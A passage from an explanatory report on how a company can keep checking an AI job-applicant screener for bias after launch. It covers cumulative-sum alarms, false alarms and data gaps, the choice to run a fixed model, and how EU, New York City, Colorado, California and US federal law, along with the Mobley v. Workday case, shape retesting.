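Between full tests, the company can follow the gap in pass rates among real applicants. A simple average since launch is a poor way to do this because it becomes steadily less sensitive. Cano and colleagues show that after t decisions, the next one can move such an average by at most 1/t. If the screener makes 10,000 decisions with no gap and then 500 with a gap of 20 percentage points, the overall gap is only about 1 point.

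A cumulative-sum alarm, a method from the 1950s, adds up how far recent readings exceed a limit:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + gap − limit − slack)

The slack is a small allowance for noise. The sum never falls below zero, so a long period of good results can't offset a later problem. Narla set the limit on the gap at 0.10 and the slack at 0.01, with an alarm when the sum goes above 0.10. The table applies these settings to five invented readings.

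| Reading | Gap | Amount above limit and slack | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The fourth reading brings the sum to exactly 0.10, which is not above the threshold, and the fifth sets off the alarm. A sudden gap of 0.30 would set it off at once. A steady gap of 0.12 would take 11 readings, or almost a year at one reading a month, and a steady gap of 0.11 would never set it off.

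Narla tested these settings only on simulated drift, in which the gap moved partway back to its pre-repair size. *KAISEN* (2026) uses the same method on gaps between patient groups and reports the average number of readings before a false alarm and how long the alarm takes to detect a real change. Any such alarm should come with both figures. The paper describes this as an initial probe, not a validated tool.

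*FairMon* (2026) is a program that checks written fairness requirements while a system runs. In its example, the requirement is that error rates be similar across groups. The distribution company can't measure all of its screener's error rates, but it could monitor pass rates.

### Cost, false alarms and missing data

Repeated testing is less of a burden than it might seem, at least for scores and decisions. In October 2026, one of Facchini's runs of 5,400 calls took about 66 minutes. The screener's regression set needs 4,000 requests for each comparison. Staff time is a larger burden, especially where people have to judge written answers or investigate an alarm. Liu notes that a fixed schedule will be too slow when conditions change quickly and wasteful when they don't, and suggests using a lightweight continuous measurement to decide when to do a full audit. That seems sensible, although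 Liu has not shown that it works better than a fixed schedule.

False alarms are harder to avoid. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 46% within a year and 84% within three. Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor with a fixed chance of error at each step will almost certainly be wrong eventually. A company can instead limit the chance of any error over the whole period, but this requires wider margins, which delay the detection of real changes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) takes a similar approach to setting the threshold of a cumulative-sum alarm. A company can also respond to an alarm by running the regression set, and switch the screener off only if it fails that test too.

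The readings can be very noisy. With 200 men and 150 women, the measured gap in pass rates has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, as large as Narla's limit, so the company would have to combine applicants from several adverts into each reading.

The company may not know which applicants belong to which group. A paired test avoids this problem because the tester chooses the names, but comparing pass rates among real applicants requires knowing their sex and race. The company could ask applicants to volunteer this information and store it where neither the screener nor the recruiter can see it. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, and some will reasonably object to being asked. The supermarket has the same problem, since it can't give older shoppers priority without collecting ages.

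Even complete data may include too few people from small groups to show whether software treats them fairly. Davis and colleagues had data on 1.74 million operations, but by race they could compare only Black and white patients, because the other groups had too few patients in each quarter of the year. A company with a few hundred applicants a year will learn more about such groups from paired tests and complaints than from its pass rates.

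### Running a fixed model

The company could avoid much of this by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and running it on its own computers. No provider could then retire the model, point its name to a different model or add a filter. Facchini excludes such models from the theory because the organisation that is responsible for the decisions also controls when the model changes. The company would also have to keep the software that runs the model unchanged, because a different version or setting can alter close decisions. It could also use repairs that need access to the model's internals, such as editing activations.

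Choosing a dated version from a commercial provider gives weaker protection. GPT-4.1's results changed even though it was a dated version. Anthropic promises not to change its dated versions, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

Keeping the model fixed removes only the first of the four kinds of change. Recruiters can still replace the supervisors' profiles, different people can apply, and the company or the public can adopt a stricter standard. Davis and colleagues left the surgical models unchanged for ten years, and the models' gaps still changed. A fixed model also keeps whatever bias it has until somebody replaces it, and the replacement will need its own full test.

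## What the law requires, and when it requires another check

So far the distribution company has set its own timetable for testing the screener. The law sets part of that timetable in only a few places. The rules differ in who is responsible, what they must show, when they must show it again, and who can enforce the duty. The table compares the rules for screening job applicants as of December 2026.

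| Rule | Who is responsible | What they have to show | When they have to show it again | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Mainly whoever builds the screener | That they checked the data for bias and the system meets the Act's requirements | After a substantial modification, with monitoring in between | National authorities |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer | Selection-rate ratios by sex and race, from an independent auditor | Every year | The city |
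| Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced | Developer and employer | An impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | The state attorney general |
| Colorado's 2026 act, from January 2027 | Developer and employer | Notices and explanations, but no bias test | Never, though the developer must report important updates | The state attorney general |
| California's employment rules | The employer and its agents | Nothing in advance, but tests count as evidence in a dispute | No fixed date, though a recent test counts for more | A state agency and applicants |
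| Title VII (federal) | The employer and its agents | Nothing in advance, but a justification if someone sues | Never | Applicants and, in principle, the EEOC |

Court settlements sometimes set a tighter schedule. Liu cites a 2024 settlement that requires an outside party to validate any new score that SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, wants to use. Another, from 2022, required Meta to report to an independent reviewer every four months. Liu also points out that the audit laws require new checks at set intervals or when the system changes, but not when the people or the market change. The factory closure that pushed the screener's ratio below 0.8 would therefore not trigger a new check.

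### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Most of the duties for such software fall on the provider, the organisation that builds the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. This applies even if another company trained the underlying model, so a distribution company that built its own screener on a commercial model would carry these duties itself.

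The builder has to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This is hard to do for software built on someone else's model, because the builder usually can't inspect the training text. For systems developed without training a model, the duty covers only the test data, and a company that only writes instructions for a finished model might argue that this rule applies to it.

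If a system keeps learning after its release, the Act also requires the builder to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the system's later inputs. The screener's model doesn't learn from applications, but each year the company replaces the supervisors' profiles with those of successful hires, which could have the same effect. It is unclear whether that counts as learning under the Act.

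Before release, the builder carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring software, the builder does this itself. The system needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification, which broadly means an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change in the system's purpose. The builder also has to collect data on how the system performs throughout its life, but Liu notes that the Act doesn't specify what in those data should lead to a review. An employer that uses the system also has to monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

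None of these duties applies to hiring software yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date for employment and credit systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the change. Once the EU publishes the standards, builders that follow them will be legally presumed to comply.

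The amendment also keeps an exemption for older systems. If a private company puts its screener into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. An employer could therefore run an unassessed screener for years. An unannounced change of model may or may not count as a significant design change, and the employer may not know it happened.

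One provision could help with that last problem by requiring a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the builder on the information and technical access the builder needs to comply. The amendment makes breaching this duty punishable by a fine. The agreement would be an obvious place for the builder to demand notice before the model changes, which the public contracts that Facchini read did not guarantee.

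### Collecting race in order to check for racial bias

EU data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so the company can compare the pass rates of men and women under the ordinary rules. It needs a special legal basis to do the same for ethnic groups.

The original AI Act gave one to builders of high-risk systems. The European Union has now extended it to employers that use those systems, and to builders and users of other AI systems, because bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system. The organisation may process sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary to find or correct bias, and only if it

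- cannot do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data
- limits reuse of the data and applies strong security, such as replacing names with codes
- controls and documents who has access
- does not pass the data to anyone else
- deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- records why it needed the data.

The condition about synthetic data matters most for the screener. The company can check requirement A by running a paired test with invented names, so it doesn't need real applicants' ethnicity for that. Requirement B compares the pass rates of real groups, which can't be measured with invented applicants. The company therefore has a good argument that it needs real applicants' ethnicity data for B, but it would have to put that argument in writing.

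The duty to delete also makes repeated testing harder. If the company corrects a bias in March and deletes the ethnic data, it can't use the same records in October to see whether the bias has returned, and would have to collect the data from new applicants. The extension is also only a permission for employers, and does not require them to check for bias.

### New York City's annual audit

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. As Liu notes, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty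 to audit, although other laws may still forbid the disparity.

The choice of measure can hide a gap between groups. When a tool gives only scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose two equally large groups' average scores differ by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the earlier example of cutoffs. The lower-scoring group's share above the median is about 0.85 times the other group's. If the employer interviews only the top tenth or so, the ratio of the groups' selection rates is about 0.72.

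An annual audit can also remain valid after the model it examined has been replaced. If an auditor had finished auditing a Gemini-based screener a week before Google pointed that model's name to a different model in October 2026, the audit would have remained valid for almost another year.

Compliance appears to be poor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Those numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer with a bad audit result can also stop using the tool, or decide that the law never covered it, and publish nothing.

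The city's enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Colorado drops the assessment

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required employers to take care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment. According to Liu, they would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. This schedule would have caught both slow and sudden changes, at least if the employer learned of them.

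Colorado's AI act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk programme and the impact assessment. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

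The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. Software that scores applicants clearly qualifies if the employer rejects everyone who scores below 70. The employer has to tell applicants that it uses such software. Within 30 days of turning someone down, it has to explain in plain language the software's role in the decision and how to ask for more details, including the software's version number. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

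The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the underlying evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. This standard is sensible, but the experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that people find it hard to meet. Reviewing one application also can't reveal a difference in pass rates, and the new law doesn't require anyone to calculate that difference.

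The law requires a developer to notify employers of any update that it knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the outputs. These updates include changes to a model's parameters or default settings. Developers must keep version identifiers and change logs for three years, and employers must keep the records needed to show that they complied. Facchini lacked version records like these when trying to confirm which model had answered in 2025.

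However, the company that trained the model may never have to send this notice. The law doesn't treat a company as a developer if someone else built its component into hiring software without its actual knowledge. The duty to notify also covers only software that the developer marketed, configured or licensed for such decisions. A company that sells general access to a model could be exempt on both grounds. An employer that builds its own screener on that model would then depend on the model company's ordinary announcements.

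Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if it can be corrected. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year of this work, which it assumed would need 0.4 of a full-time post. Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and complying with the new act is not a defence. In those cases, the court divides fault between the developer and the employer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

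### California's rules on evidence

California applies its general employment discrimination law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act, to automated decisions, and regulations in force since October 2025 explain how. The regulations make testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence when an applicant claims discrimination, though they don't require an employer to test its software. A court can consider how good and how recent the test was, what it covered, its results, and what the employer did about them. Employers must keep the data from automated decisions for four years.

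This gives the distribution company a reason to retest but doesn't set a date. A test run before a change of model would be weaker evidence than one run after it, and a failed test that the company ignored could hurt its case. The regulations also let an applicant point to the absence of a test, so employers who might think it safer not to test have less reason to avoid it.

### The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact

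Federal law doesn't require regular tests either. Its influence comes from the threat of a lawsuit, especially over disparate impact. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that a power company could not demand a high school diploma or an intelligence test that excluded more Black workers and had no significant link to job performance. The company's intent did not matter. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

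1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

Federal guidelines from 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, explain how an employer can justify a selection method. They generally call for a validation study, which provides evidence that the method measures or predicts job performance.

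On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department declared these guidelines unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has an incentive to make decisions by race, and that the government may not pressure it to do so. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was unlawful discrimination.

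The office concludes that unequal results can create liability only where they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It draws support from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. It would limit disparate-impact cases in three respects:

- The employer needs only a rational, valid business purpose, and common requirements such as aptitude tests count as job-related unless shown otherwise.
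- The applicant has to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- The applicant has to prove that an alternative would work equally well for the employer, including on cost.

The office also objects to the burden of validation. It counts 19 to 34 items of "essential" documentation, depending on the kind of study.

Suppose a woman rejected by the screener challenges its rule that marks down career gaps. Under the 1978 guidelines, the company would need evidence that gaps are related to how well someone supervises a warehouse shift. Under the office's reading, it might only have to say that recent experience is useful. She would then have to prove that dropping the rule would leave the company no worse off, probably without having seen the software.

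### The case against the opinion

The statute's wording and *Griggs* both pose difficulties for the Office of Legal Counsel. "Necessity" ordinarily means more than "convenient" or "helpful", although the office cites cases in which courts have read the word loosely. In *Griggs*, the trial court found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled for the workers because Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination anyway, since Duke Power introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be a fair reading of the history, but the Supreme Court didn't give it as a reason for its ruling.

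The case for looking at results is stronger with software, because a model can put women at a disadvantage even if nobody at the employer or the model company wanted it to. A search for likely intent would miss this. When Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected earlier to the agency's enforcement plan, she stressed the growing use of AI tools in employment and their "inherent biases", according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

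The office is most worried about separate cutoffs for different races, which treat two people with the same score differently. It is less worried about a company deleting a useless rule for everyone. But it regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, an employer that kept rewriting its instructions until the racial ratio passed 0.8 would be taking a legal risk. The risk would be lower if the employer could show that each deleted rule had little to do with the job.

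The opinion has less bearing on paired tests, because they detect different treatment, which the office agrees is unlawful when intentional. A court might still have to decide whether a preference nobody knew about counts as the employer's intent. The employer would find it harder to deny intent if it had seen the test result and kept using the screener.

The office also insists that white and male applicants have the same right as anyone else to bring disparate-impact claims. This matters for current software because many of the recent models Gao and colleagues tested favoured women and Black applicants.

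### What the opinion leaves in place

The opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind the courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains in *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). Private plaintiffs can still sue unless courts rule otherwise, according to Arnall Golden Gregory, and states can still enforce their own laws. The office expressly leaves age discrimination aside, because the Constitution gives age less protection than race.

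Before the office issued its opinion, a 2025 executive order had told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, and the EEOC had ended its investigations based on it. The 1978 guidelines were still in effect at that point, but the opinion gives the EEOC grounds to withdraw or rewrite them.

Employers now face less risk of federal enforcement, but their risk of being sued by applicants is nearly as great as before. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that labour economists had seen fewer new clients asking for broad audits in recent years. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told the outlet that many of today's decisions are unlikely to reach court before President Trump's term ends. A company that stops testing now may therefore have to defend its screener under a different administration, without test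 records that could help its case.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known private case, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells the screening software, rather than the employers that use it. According to HR Dive, he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's tools, and was rejected each time. Some rejections came almost immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made them. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability, and other applicants have since joined the case.

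Workday denies the claims. It says that its customers control their own hiring, that its tools assess only qualifications, and that it tests them for harm to protected groups. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

Workday may be responsible even though it did not employ these applicants or plan to. Discrimination law mainly covers employers, but it also covers their agents. According to the law firm Akin, the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had handed over to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make it their agent. That was enough for the case to continue, but the applicants still have to prove it.

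In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let applicants over 40 pursue their age claims against Workday collectively. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could settle the central question of whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them. Workday had warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and in July she refused to allow an immediate appeal on that point.

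Her ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt with later additions to the case. The table is based on Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

| Claim | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, race and age discrimination under California law | Continues | Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters |
| Disability discrimination against Jill Hughes | Continues | Her new allegations about proxies were within what the court had permitted |
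| Disparate impact on FaithLinh Rowe as an Asian American | Dismissed | She had not asked permission to add a race claim |
| Workday's liability as an employer that uses the tools for its own hiring | Dismissed | The applicants had not asked permission to add this theory |

Both dismissals were for procedural reasons, so they reveal nothing about whether the tools are fair. Mobley's own earlier claims were not at issue.

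The California decision could affect many software companies, because the judge held that under state law a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is also liable. She also allowed applicants from other states to rely on California law, because the alleged conduct took place in California. Hughes alleges that the software can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Deleting a protected field would not remove proxies like these.

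The case may not involve language models. Published accounts describe "AI" and "algorithm-based" screening tools without specifying the type. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, before employers could buy screening software built on today's large language models, so at least the earliest rejections must have had another cause. The ruling on who can be liable would still matter for language models, because it depends on what the vendor's software does in hiring and not on how it works.

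### Voluntary standards

Three voluntary documents call for repeated checks. IEEE 7003, an engineers' association's standard on bias in algorithms, calls for organisations to keep a "bias profile", a record of the risks they have considered and the decisions they have made, and to update it throughout the system's life. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, reassess risks and effects on people at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and carry out regular internal audits. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations evaluate fairness, document the results and monitor systems in use.

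In each case, the organisation chooses the measure, the limit and the interval between reviews. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a process for managing AI, but not that its screener would pass a name test. The documents are most useful to a company that has already written a specific requirement, because they prompt it to name a responsible person and plan the next review.

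### One screener in five places

Suppose that in March 2027 the company uses the same screener in five places. In each, 36% of women and 50% of men pass because of the rule about career gaps, a ratio of 0.72. The table assumes that Colorado's new law took effect on schedule.

| Place | Does anyone have to look for the disparity? | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | No | If someone sues under Title VII, the company has to justify the rule; on the Justice Department's reading, almost any sensible reason would do |
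| New York City | Yes, an auditor calculates the ratio every year and the company publishes it | Publishing it satisfies the audit law, but an applicant can still sue for discrimination |
| Colorado | No, but rejected applicants get an explanation and can ask for a human review | State discrimination law decides, and following the new act is no defence |
| California | No, but the lack of a recent test could count against the company | Unlawful unless the company can show a business necessity for the rule |
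| Netherlands | Not under the AI Act until December 2027, and perhaps not then if the screener's design stays the same | Unlawful under EU equality law unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim |

If the screener disadvantaged older applicants instead, New York's auditor would not have to check for this, because the audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity. The federal appeals court that covers Georgia ruled in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016) that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, so a rejected applicant there aged 40 or over could not bring one. Judge Lin decided the opposite in the Workday case, but her ruling doesn't bind courts in Georgia.
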